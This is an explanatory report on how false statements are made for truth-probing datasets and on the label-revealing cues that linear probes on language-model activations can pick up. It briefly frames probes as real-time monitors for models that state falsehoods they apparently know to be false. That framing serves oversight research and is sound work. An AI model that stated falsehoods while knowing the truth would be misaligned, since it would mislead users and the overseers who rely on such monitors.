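# How false statements are made for truth-probing datasets, and what probes learn from them

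## What is a truth probe, and why do its false statements have to be manufactured?

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and sorts statements into true and false. Probing was used for other properties before it was applied to truth. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general technique as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. A truth probe might show something that the model's output does not, because language models sometimes produce a false statement even though they apparently have the correct information, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) adds the practical reason that a probe can monitor a model in real time with almost no extra overhead.

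Marks and Tegmark use "truth" narrowly, to mean the factual correctness of a plain declarative sentence. They leave out answers to questions, insincere opinions, and false statements a user has asked for.

Training a probe takes sentences labelled true and false. True ones are easy to find in encyclopaedias and databases, but there is no comparable source of false ones. Collections of myths and debunked rumours exist, but they differ from encyclopaedia facts in subject and tone, and a classifier could separate the two by tone alone. There are also many ways to make a statement false. A false sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace could name any place where she was not born. Whoever builds the dataset has to choose one, and the choice affects what the probe learns.

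### From a sentence to a score

A language model given the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a long vector of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models probed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A truth probe usually uses only one of these vectors per sentence.

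The vector normally comes from the last token, the full stop, because only that position can draw on the whole statement. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation over "Curie" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name Warsaw or some other city. Marks and Tegmark prefer the full stop to the last word because the activation over the last word can depend mostly on the word itself rather than on whether the sentence is true.

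Choosing the layer takes more judgement. Poulis and colleagues train a separate probe at every layer. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the search by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. This led them to layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their published code runs the model over a dataset, saves the activations at the chosen layers, and trains the probes on the saved vectors without changing the language model.

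Most probes use logistic regression. Let $x$ be a statement's activation after subtracting the average activation of the training set, and let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The probe has one weight per dimension, collected in a vector $w$, and its estimate that the statement is true is

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means searching for the $w$ that minimises

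$$L(w)=-\sum_i\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w^{\top}x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^{\top}x_i)\big)\Big],$$

a loss that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. Researchers call the resulting $w$ a truth direction, since it points from the region the probe labels false towards the region it labels true.

The difference-in-means probe needs no search at all. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

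$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

A new statement's score is $\theta^{\top}x$, its position along that line. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. For test statements of the same kind as the training data, they replace $\theta$ with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. They prove that logistic regression gives this same direction when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

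A probe can fit its training sentences by memorising their quirks, so researchers test it on statements they held back. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a common split of 80% for training and 20% for testing. Wu and Wei use a stricter split, in which all the statements about a given relation, such as "was born in" or "was directed by", go into either the training set or the test set.

Researchers often score probes by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly at a chosen threshold between "true" and "false". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A score well below 0.5 means the probe separates the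 classes but ranks them in the wrong order.

Accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly. For example, a probe that scored every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.7 would have a perfect AUROC of 1.0. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would label every statement true, so its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%.

### One fact, five falsehoods

Databases often store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A template turns the triple into a sentence. Wu and Wei write one template per relation, for instance "{h} was born in {t}.", where {h} stands for the subject and {t} for the object. They fill it once with the right object and once with a wrong one. The label comes from the database, so no person or model has to judge the sentence.

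The Curie sentence above combines two triples, one for the place and one for the year, and making either one false makes the sentence false. The Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* gives her birthplace as Warsaw and her birth date as 7 November 1867, and its page *Albert Einstein* gives his birthplace as Ulm.

| Construction | Where the falsehood comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | a place drawn at random from a list | Marie Curie was born in Montevideo in 1867. |
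| Object swap | the true birthplace of another person, Einstein | Marie Curie was born in Ulm in 1867. |
| Near miss | a wrong place chosen for its plausibility, here another Polish city | Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867. |
| Numerical perturbation | the true year plus two | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869. |
| Claim written from scratch | a person or a model composes a new claim | Marie Curie discovered penicillin. |

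These categories overlap a little. The year 1869 is both a near miss and an altered number, and a random draw could happen to pick Ulm.

Each of the first four rows differs from the true sentence only in the words that decide the label, so the two form a minimal pair. The penicillin claim has no such true counterpart. Writing one, such as "Marie Curie discovered polonium", would turn the method back into substitution.

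### How the edit gets into the direction

A probe's training data contain only sentences and labels, so the probe will use any feature that differs between the true and false statements, not just truth. The difference-in-means formula shows this simply.

Suppose that every true statement has an edited false twin, and write their activations as

$$x_i^{+}=h_i+t,\qquad x_i^{-}=h_i+f+e_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is what the twins share: Curie, the topic of birth, the template. The vectors $t$ and $f$ are whatever the model adds for a true and for a false statement, supposing that it adds anything. Everything else that the edit changed goes into $e_i$. Averaging over $N$ pairs and subtracting gives

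$$\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+}-x_i^{-}\right)=(t-f)-\bar e,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the $e_i$. The shared content has cancelled, which is the main attraction of minimal pairs. The average effect of the editing procedure has not cancelled, and it is now part of the "truth direction".

More data will not remove a property that most of the edits share. Peculiarities of single edits, such as Montevideo being a port or Ulm having a tall church, average out over thousands of pairs. But if nearly every false sentence contains an unexpected place name, unexpectedness remains in $\bar e$, and ten times as many pairs will only estimate $\bar e$ more precisely. Testing on held-out statements will not reveal the problem either if the same procedure made them.

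The formula is a simplification, since a real network may not just add these ingredients together. Still, other work on probes arrives at the same structure. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) subtracts the activation of an incorrect answer from that of a correct answer to the same question, while tracking a second property, the model's own judgement of each answer. The subtraction exactly cancels the question's contribution, but the second property remains in the difference whenever the two answers differ on it.

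In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) objects that the method requires two contrasting sets of text but does not specify how to write them, and that the number researchers report does not show what wording was used. The paper studies whether models register that they are being tested, but it points out that the same subtraction is used to build directions for truthfulness.

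When claims are written from scratch, $\theta$ includes more differences unrelated to truth, because there is no common $h_i$ to cancel. If the true half is mostly about birthplaces and the false half mostly about discoveries, $\theta$ also includes the average difference between those topics.

The editing term remains under logistic regression, whose direction in the Gaussian case above is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(t-f-\bar e)$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which statements of the same class hardly vary, so a small but highly consistent trace of the edit can affect a fitted probe more than a difference of means. Fitted weights are also harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that a classifier may weight some dimensions only to cancel noise they share with informative ones, in which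 case $w$ need not point along the difference between the classes.

### What the construction controls

Whoever makes the false statements determines, deliberately or not, how certain it is that they are false, how plausible they are, how often each word appears in the true and false halves of the dataset, and what surface cues the wording contains.

Swapping the object in a true statement doesn't always make it false. For example, replacing the prize in the true triple (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) with Einstein's, the Nobel Prize in Physics, gives "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics." The dataset labels this false, but she won that prize in 1903. Wu and Wei point out that a swap is certain to produce a false statement only when the subject has a single object for that relation, and they restrict their data to relations that come close to this. False statements meant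 to be close to the truth can also turn out to be true. "Marie Curie was born in the Russian Empire" may seem like a plausible wrong answer for someone from Warsaw, but the city was part of the Russian Empire when she was born there in 1867.

Plausibility has a standard measure, which is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. The model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. Since products of many small numbers become vanishingly small, researchers work with log probabilities, which add:

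$$\log P(w_1\ldots w_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(w_k\mid w_1\ldots w_{k-1}).$$

A long sentence gets a low total merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the inverse probability of the text, normalised by its length:

$$\mathrm{perplexity}=P(w_1\ldots w_n)^{-1/n}.$$

High perplexity means the text was, on average, hard to predict. The everyday word for this is "surprise", and one can measure it on a whole sentence or a single word.

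The choice matters for edited facts. If, to use invented numbers, a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 after "Marie Curie was born in" and "Montevideo" 0.0001, then "Montevideo" is 5,000 times less likely. But if the sentence has nine tokens, counting the full stop, and the other eight keep their probabilities, its perplexity rises only by a factor of about 2.6, because perplexity averages the log-probabilities of all nine tokens. Kraków would presumably fall somewhere between the two cities, which is the reason for choosing it.

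Word frequency is a property of the whole collection, so no single pair reveals it. Imagine a thousand true birthplaces, with London and Paris among them many times over, and a thousand wrong ones drawn evenly from a world gazetteer. A probe could then do well by treating big capitals as true and obscure towns as false. If a word $w$ contributes on average a vector $v_w$ to the activation, the difference of means picks up

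$$\sum_w\big(p_{\text{true}}(w)-p_{\text{false}}(w)\big)\,v_w,$$

where the two $p$'s are the word's frequencies in each half. The sum vanishes when the frequencies match. Marks and Tegmark aim for this in their *cities* dataset, where they draw each wrong country in proportion to how often it occurs in the true statements.

Surface cues are any other features of the wording that reveal the label. Some arise from the fact itself. "The University of Warsaw is in Warsaw" repeats a word, and replacing the last word with "Ulm" removes the repetition, which a classifier can detect without any information about geography. For this reason, Wu and Wei drop triples whose subject and object share a word. Other cues arise from the writer's habits, such as sentence length, hedging or a favourite verb. The earlier true sentence about Warsaw contains a date, but the penicillin claim doesn't. If a whole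 dataset followed that pattern, a classifier could label every statement correctly by checking for digits, without any information about Marie Curie.

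## What happens when a wrong item is drawn at random?

Random substitution takes the least effort of the five constructions because it needs only a table of facts and a random number generator. One of the first truth-probing datasets, the True-False dataset, used it. Azaria and Mitchell built the dataset for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) because they could not find an existing one that met their needs. They wanted clearly true or clearly false sentences on several unrelated topics, about things that a language model's training data would have covered.

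### The True-False dataset

The dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics. The sentences on one topic, scientific facts, came from ChatGPT. For the other five, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table with one row per item and one column per property. The row for hydrogen, for instance, holds its symbol, its standard state and its group in the periodic table. A template turns one cell into a true sentence, such as "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States". To make a false sentence, they picked another row at random and used its value for the same property. If that value was the same as the correct one, they drew again.

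Some of the resulting falsehoods are ordinary errors, such as "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". Others are absurd, such as a sentence describing the whale as having a long, tubular snout and a powerful ability to dig for termites, presumably the table's description of an aardvark. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced the study in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and criticised the dataset for trivially incorrect statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

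Azaria and Mitchell trained a small nonlinear neural network as the probe, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so there is no single truth direction to inspect. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. The table gives the accuracies for layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 2-7B, the layer with the highest average accuracy.

| Topic | Sentences | Source of the facts | Azaria and Mitchell | Servedio and colleagues |
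|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | SimpleMaps | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Inventions | 876 | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | PubChem's periodic table | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Animals | 1,008 | National Geographic Kids | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Companies | 1,200 | Forbes Global 2000 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | ChatGPT, checked by two people | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

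The two sets of results agree closely, but Servedio and colleagues reran only the probe training. They used the published dataset because the original code for making the falsehoods had no fixed random seed and would have produced different sentences each time. They trained 20 probes per layer, where the original study had trained three. The agreement therefore shows that training is stable, but we don't know how much the scores would change with a new random draw of falsehoods.

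Testing on an unseen topic stops the probe from using cues found in only one topic. As a check, Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of classifier on the outputs of BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it averaged only 0.54. But when cities are the test topic, the false statements in four of the five training topics still come from the same random replacement, so traces of that procedure can carry over to the test.

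Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the topics differ because the model's training data contained much more about cities and companies than about elements and most animals. If so, some of the errors come from gaps in the training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label the statement false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for doing so.

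### Three pools to draw from

"At random" is incomplete until someone says which items are eligible. Researchers who work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples, faced this question before truth probes existed. Their graphs store only true facts, while the models that they train to predict missing facts also need false ones. For Marie Curie's birthplace, the three main options look like this:

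| Pool | What can replace "Warsaw" | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Any entity | anything in the database | Marie Curie was born in Top Gun. |
| Right type | any city | Marie Curie was born in Montevideo. |
| Same column | any birthplace listed in the table | Marie Curie was born in Ulm. |

Replacing an item in a true statement with one drawn at random from all entities usually produces nonsense. For the true triple (Tom Cruise, starred in, Top Gun), *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) lists London and Mount Everest as possible replacements for the film, and recommends drawing only from films, such as *Inception*.

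That restriction requires a type label for every entity and a rule about which types each relation accepts. The third pool needs neither, because it consists of the entities that already appear in that position of the relation (*Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, 2025).

The difference between the second and third pools is easiest to see when the wrong item replaces the subject. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives "Barack Obama starred in Star Trek" as a falsehood that has the right types but is irrelevant, and "Leonard Nimoy starred in Star Wars" as a good one. The second pool contains all people, so it can produce either sentence. Because the third pool is limited to people who have starred in something, most of them actors, it produces far more sentences like the one about Nimoy.

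Azaria and Mitchell used the third pool, the other values in the same column. Every value in a column is true of some row, so their false sentences are close to object swaps. Yet this pool also produced the flying zebra, because flying is a valid entry in a column about locomotion. A value from the same column fits the sentence, but how plausible it is depends on how similar the rows are. Untidy columns produce worse sentences. Servedio and colleagues found "The crocodile has a habitat of various", and another false sentence in the dataset credits Joseph-Armand Bombardier with inventing "the orangutan conservation".

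*CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark for models trained on knowledge graphs, reports that the best of these models can trivially distinguish true triples from random false ones. Language models can behave differently. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on statements built from 500 triples in eight languages. The false statements contained either a random entity or one chosen through the same property. In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models rejected the same-property falsehoods at least as often as the random ones. When the object was replaced in English statements, Llama-3.1-8B correctly rejected 76% of the same-property falsehoods and 67% of the random ones.

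Park and colleagues suggest that the models give unstable answers about nonsensical sentences because such sentences lie outside their training data. They asked the models to judge sentences and did not train probes, so the result doesn't show that nonsense is hard for a probe to classify. A model may give an unreliable answer about a bizarre sentence even if its activations differ sharply from those for a normal one.

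### How many answers are possible

Servedio and colleagues also object that the dataset mixes properties with very different numbers of possible values. An element's standard state is solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of about 200 countries. Guessing is right about half the time in both cases, because the probe judges one sentence at a time and about half of the sentences are true. But the number of values still affects how much the model has to know and which shortcuts are available.

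Knowing that strontium is a metal is enough to reject "Strontium appears in its standard state as Gas". Rejecting "Qujing is a city in Bolivia" requires knowing roughly where Qujing is, or at least recognizing that the name looks Chinese. The cities topic also includes sentences such as "Amman is a name of a country", where the only possible values are "city" and "country", so there is only one wrong answer and the draw is no longer random. Servedio and colleagues left these sentences out of their version of the dataset, which uses a model's perplexity to guide the choice of replacements.

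The shortcut comes from values that are unequally common. Let $p_v$ be the share of rows with value $v$. If the true value is $u$, drawing random rows until the value differs from $u$ gives $v$ with probability $p_v/(1-p_u)$. The share of $v$ among the false sentences is therefore

$$q_v=\sum_{u\neq v}p_u\,\frac{p_v}{1-p_u}.$$

When all values are equally common, $q_v=p_v$, and the value alone doesn't help predict the label. But values are often unequally common. In roughly the real proportions, 100 elements would include 88 solids, 10 gases and 2 liquids. "Solid" then appears in 88% of the true sentences but 12% of the false ones, because a solid element can only get "gas" or "liquid" as its wrong answer. "Gas" appears in 10% of the true sentences and 74% of the false ones. A classifier that labels every "solid" sentence true and the rest false would be right 88% of the time without using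 any information about which element the sentence names.

With many values, the effect almost disappears. If the most common country covers 5% of the rows and all the others are rare, it appears in about 4.8% of the false sentences. Drawing wrong countries in proportion to their frequency, as Marks and Tegmark do, therefore works well for cities. The same method fails for standard states, because picking a random row already draws values in proportion to their frequency.

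Azaria and Mitchell's probe could not learn this shortcut for its test on elements, because its training data had no sentences about elements. A probe trained and tested on elements could learn it. Elements were the probe's worst topic, but that score also covers symbols, atomic numbers and groups, so it doesn't show how well the probe did on standard states alone.

### When the random draw is true

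A random replacement can make a statement true by accident, like the swap that gave Curie the Nobel Prize in Physics. Azaria and Mitchell's rule of drawing again prevents this only when the new value is identical to the old one. For example, a public copy of their dataset labels "Industrial and Commercial Bank of China operates in the industry of Banking" false. True sentences about other banks in the same copy have "banking" with a lowercase b, so the code probably treated "banking" and "Banking" as different values.

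Other cases are harder to catch, such as "Blaise Pascal lived in Poland/France", which the dataset also labels false. According to the World History Encyclopedia, Pascal was born in Clermont-Ferrand, in central France, and his family moved to Paris. The sentence is at least half true, but "Poland/France" doesn't match the entry in Pascal's own row, whatever that entry is.

A larger database allows a better check. Park and colleagues looked up every altered triple in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph from which they had extracted 788 million triples. If the triple was there, they drew again until they got one that was not. This guarantees only that the altered triples were missing from Wikidata, though Park and colleagues write that it guarantees they are all false. A person may have lived in a country without anyone having added that fact to Wikidata. Treating everything missing from a database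 as false is called the closed-world assumption. *CoDEx* adopts the opposite, open-world assumption, under which a missing triple is considered unseen rather than false.

How much this matters depends on the pool. Let $C$ be the pool, $T$ the set of values that are really true of the subject, and $K$ the part of $T$ that the database records. After removing the recorded values, a uniform draw is accidentally true with probability

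$$\frac{|C\cap(T\setminus K)|}{|C\setminus K|}.$$

Suppose two true values are missing from the database. In a pool of a million entities, the chance of drawing one of them is 1 in 500,000. In a pool of 50 countries it is 1 in 25, so 4% of the "false" labels would be wrong. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large comparison of knowledge graph models, acknowledges that an altered triple can state a true fact but considers the risk low because there are so many possible triples. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* doesn't check for true triples when it draws from all entities. This reasoning holds for huge pools but gets weaker as the pool shrinks, and using a smaller pool is the usual way to make the falsehoods more sensible.

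*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* describes a compromise, the local closed-world assumption. If a database contains any answer for a subject and relation, one assumes that it contains all of them. Azaria and Mitchell's rule relies on a similar assumption about each cell of their tables. That assumption is reasonable for an element's symbol but poor for the countries where an inventor lived.

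The assumption is safest for relations with a single answer, such as a person's city of birth, which is why Wu and Wei use only relations that are close to single-answer. Even then, shared names can make a supposedly false statement true. The True-False dataset labels "Montreal is a city in United States" false, but Wisconsin has a small city called Montreal.

For relations with several answers, someone has to check the candidates. *CoDEx* labelled all the candidate false triples for two of its three datasets by hand and kept only those labelled false. In 81% of the disagreements between these labels and another annotator's, the paper's label was true and the annotator's was false, so the paper's standard for calling a triple false was stricter.

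## What changes when the wrong answer is borrowed from another true fact?

An object swap makes a false statement by giving a subject the true object of another subject in the same relation, as when Marie Curie is given Einstein's birthplace. Azaria and Mitchell used a similar method, drawing objects at random from the same column. Planned swaps can make every object appear equally often in the true and false statements, which random draws achieve only roughly.

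Without this balance, statements with certain endings can be mostly true. Many of the world's large cities are in China, so many true statements about where cities are end in "China". If few of the false ones do, a probe can score well by identifying the last word, which is easy to find in the activations. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations over the last word of each statement, those ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

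### How Marks and Tegmark built *cities*

Marks and Tegmark built their *cities* dataset from a list of world cities in GeoNames, a public gazetteer. They wanted facts that the models almost certainly knew, so they kept only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries. They dropped any city that shared its name with another on the list, which reduces the risk of accidental truths like the one about Montreal. They also dropped city-states, which would have produced sentences like "The city of Singapore is in Singapore".

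Each remaining city appears in one true and one false statement, so its name alone doesn't help predict the label. The published examples are "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). Sevastopol is an odd choice for a dataset of uncontroversial facts, because Russia annexed it in 2014.

Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to their frequency so that statements ending in "China", for example, would not be disproportionately true.

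### How well does frequency matching work?

This report's own calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how much the weighting helps. Suppose a dataset has 100 cities, with 30 in China and 5 in each of 14 other countries. Each city gets one true and one false statement, so 30 of the 100 true statements end in "China".

If all the wrong countries are equally likely, each of the 70 cities outside China has a 1 in 14 chance of drawing "China". If the draw follows the frequencies, the chance is 30 in 95, because a city's own country, with its 5 cities, is not available. The expected numbers of false statements ending in "China" are

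$$70\times\frac{1}{14}=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 70\times\frac{30}{95}\approx 22.1.$$

The third option is an exact permutation, which rearranges the 100 countries from the true statements so that no city is paired with its own country. "China" then ends exactly 30 false statements.

| How the wrong country is chosen | False statements ending in "China" | Share of "China" endings that are true | Accuracy from the last word alone |
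|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong countries equally likely | 5 | 86% | 62.5% |
| In proportion to frequency | 22.1 | 58% | 54% |
| Exact permutation | 30 | 50% | 50% |

The last column is for a rule that labels every statement ending in "China" true and all others false. With equally likely countries, the rule correctly labels the 30 true statements ending in "China" and the 95 false statements ending in another country, or 125 out of 200.

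Frequency matching removes about two-thirds of the rule's advantage over guessing. It can't remove all of it, because a Chinese city can never be given "China" as its wrong answer. Only 70 of the 100 draws can produce "China", and each would need to do so with a probability of 30 in 70, rather than 30 in 95, for "China" to appear as often in false statements as in true ones.

An easy way to make an exact permutation is to sort the cities by country and then shift the column of countries down by 30 places, moving the last 30 to the top. Every city gets a wrong country because no country has more than 30 cities. But this shift gives the Chinese cities only six different wrong countries among them, so it is better to shuffle the column at random and then swap entries until no city has its own country.

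A permutation is possible only if the most common answer covers no more than half of the rows. It would fail for the chemical elements in the earlier example, where 88 of 100 are solids. Those 88 would need wrong answers, but only 12 are available from the other elements.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording of Marks and Tegmark's datasets reveals the labels. It trained classifiers on the words and short word sequences in the statements, without any activations. The classifiers scored close to 0.5, or chance, on most of the datasets, which suggests that single words reveal little about the label, as Marks and Tegmark intended.

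The words in *cities* still contain some information about which statements are true. *How High Is 0.6?* also reports that a classifier trained on *cities* had an accuracy of only 0.35 on *neg_cities*, which contains the same statements with "not" inserted. A classifier that had learned nothing would have scored about 0.5. Adding "not" reverses every label, so a cue that points to true in *cities* points to false in *neg_cities*. The classifier may have learned which endings were slightly more often true, or memorised pairs of cities and countries, since the two datasets contain the same pairs.

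Balancing the endings also leaves the plausibility of the statements unbalanced, and in *cities* the true statements are still usually the more probable ones.

### Spanish words and their translations

Marks and Tegmark built a second dataset, *sp_en_trans*, from common Spanish words and their English translations. They paired half of the Spanish words with the correct translation and the other half with a random English word from the same list. For example, "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" is true, and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" is false, because "silla" means "chair."

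A word can have more than one correct translation, so a word picked at random as the wrong answer could turn out to be right. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the list by hand and deleted words that were ambiguous or had several good translations, which is practical for a few hundred statements but not for a million.

Unlike in *cities*, each Spanish word appears in only one statement, so there are no minimal pairs. The dataset relies instead on a random split to make the two groups of Spanish words similar on average.

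Grammar may also make a false statement easier to spot. Spanish infinitives end in "-ar", "-er" or "-ir", and the example above translates one with "to". A random draw can pair a verb with the translation of a noun, as in "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'neighbor'". Someone who doesn't know what "imaginar" means could still guess that this is false.

If 30% of the words were verbs, for example, a random wrong translation would pair a verb with a non-verb in about $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of the false statements. A rule that labelled these mismatches false and everything else true would be right 71% of the time. Balancing how often each English word appears would not help, because the cue is the mismatch between the two words. Swapping verbs only with verbs and nouns only with nouns would remove this cue.

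### What if the subject changes instead?

A swap can also replace the subject, as in the patching experiment Marks and Tegmark used to find where a model stores truth. They compared "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with the same sentence about Toronto. Both sentences end the same way, so a difference in activations near the end must come from the city's name earlier on.

In an object swap, the true and false statements differ in the word just before the full stop, and the probe usually reads the activation at the full stop. That activation may contain information about the word whether or not the model has worked out if the statement is true. In a subject swap, both versions end in "Canada", so the probe cannot get the label from the last word.

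If the swaps form an exact permutation, the two methods produce the same false statements and only the pairing differs.

| True statement | False statement about the same city | False statement about the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada. | Toronto is in the United States. | Hanoi is in Canada. |
| Chicago is in the United States. | Chicago is in Vietnam. | Toronto is in the United States. |
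| Hanoi is in Vietnam. | Hanoi is in Canada. | Chicago is in Vietnam. |

The second and third columns contain the same three sentences. A difference-in-means probe averages the true and false statements separately, so it finds the same direction with either pairing. Logistic regression ignores the pairing too. The pairing matters only for methods that compare individual pairs, such as patching, or when a researcher keeps each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

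With random draws, the methods produce different datasets. Suppose that, in the example with 100 cities, each true statement is paired with a false one that keeps the country but replaces the city with one drawn at random from all the cities in other countries. Each country then ends equally many true and false statements, so the last word is no longer a cue. But each Chinese city appears in 0.74 false statements on average, and each other city in 1.11. A rule that labels statements about Chinese cities true and the rest false is right 54% of the time, the same as the last-word rule under frequency matching. A probe could use this cue in the subject if the model represents which cities are Chinese, which seems likely for large cities.

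Subject swaps also need more care than object swaps to avoid accidental truths, because several cities can be in the same country. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example of Paris and Marseille, which are both in France. Replacing one with the other leaves the sentence true, so the replacement has to come from subjects with a different object.

Replacing the subject of a true statement is more likely to leave it true when the new subject is meant to be plausible. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep to a correct answer when the surrounding text contradicts it. In one condition, they changed the name in true facts to that of a similar entity, using pairs such as Newton and Leibniz. Most facts about Newton's life become false when the name changes to Leibniz, but "Newton developed calculus" stays true because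 both men developed it.

### Swaps on a large scale

Datasets of object swaps vary in how well known their subjects are. The City Locations dataset can include cities with as few as 30,000 inhabitants, according to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). Its false statements come from shuffling the true pairs, and one puts Palembang, an Indonesian city, in the Dominican Republic. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 1,392 true and 1,358 false statements in this dataset, excluding negated ones.

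A related dataset, Medical Indications, shuffles drugs and the conditions they treat. This is riskier because many drugs treat more than one condition, so a shuffled pair can be correct.

Wu and Wei made object swaps on a much larger scale in October 2026. Their truth dataset has 1,151,844 statements in minimal pairs, built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of Wikidata facts. They chose 38 relations that are close to one-to-one and kept 37. These are some of the pairs:

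| Subject and relation | True object | False object |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Darnell served in | United States Army | United States Marine Corps |
| The original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is | Hindi | Korean language |
| A. Boovaraghamoorthy is a member of the political party | All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam | National Socialist German Workers' Party |
| Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to | Russell Edward Brand | Mitzi Green |
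| The given name of Genichi Kawakami is | Gen'ichi | Angelo |

Some borrowed answers are much harder for a model to reject than others. Rejecting the Marine Corps as Darnell's branch requires knowledge of where Darnell served, but rejecting the Nazi party for a person with an Indian name only requires recognising the name. The false statement that the Kentucky State Fair operated the warship HMCS Windflower is also easy to reject.

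Wikidata contains far more obscure subjects than the *cities* dataset does, but a careless sample could consist mostly of famous ones. Wu and Wei therefore divided the subjects into ten bands by fame and sampled from each, taking at most 30,000 subjects per relation. As a result, the probe's data includes many facts that a small model may never have learned.

They dropped the 38th relation because they could find false objects for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. Such a shortage would arise if most subjects shared one answer and each object could be used no more often in false statements than in true ones, as in the example of the solid elements.

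Because the test relations are held out of training, a probe can't learn which answers are usually true in them. But some words appear in both the training and test relations. Country names, for example, are answers to three of the relations: where something is, where it originates, and where a person is a citizen. If "China" were mostly true in one of these, a probe trained on it could use that association in another, so balancing the answers within each relation is still useful.

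### What the probes achieved

Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. Their main probe reads every layer at every token and scores a sentence by its highest smoothed token score. With a million labels, its error on the Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). Each doubling of model size reduced the error by about 14%.

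Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. To reach an error of 0.20, the probe needed about 310,000 labels on the smallest model and 480 on the largest.

A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token of the prompt, did almost as well on the large models. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 lower than the main probe's on the smallest model, but less than 0.005 lower on the two largest. So in the large models, that single vector contains almost all the information the main probe can use for this task.

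The simplest explanation for the effect of size is that larger models have learned more of these facts. Results from partly trained models fit this. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the simpler probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage. But a model trained on more text may also link Bruce Darnell more strongly with the Army, so the trend doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or association.

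### The cues that remained

Two of the test relations in Wu and Wei's dataset have a spelling cue. A classifier shown each statement without its twin reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on "is a subclass of". Wu and Wei reported this and left the test set unchanged.

The cue survived in the Kawakami pair because Wu and Wei's filter for shared words treats "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" as different words. "Gen'ichi" still clearly resembles the full name, while "Angelo" doesn't. The same thing probably happens with subclasses, where "footbridge" and "bridge" overlap without sharing a whole word. Comparing sequences of letters instead of whole words would catch more of these cases.

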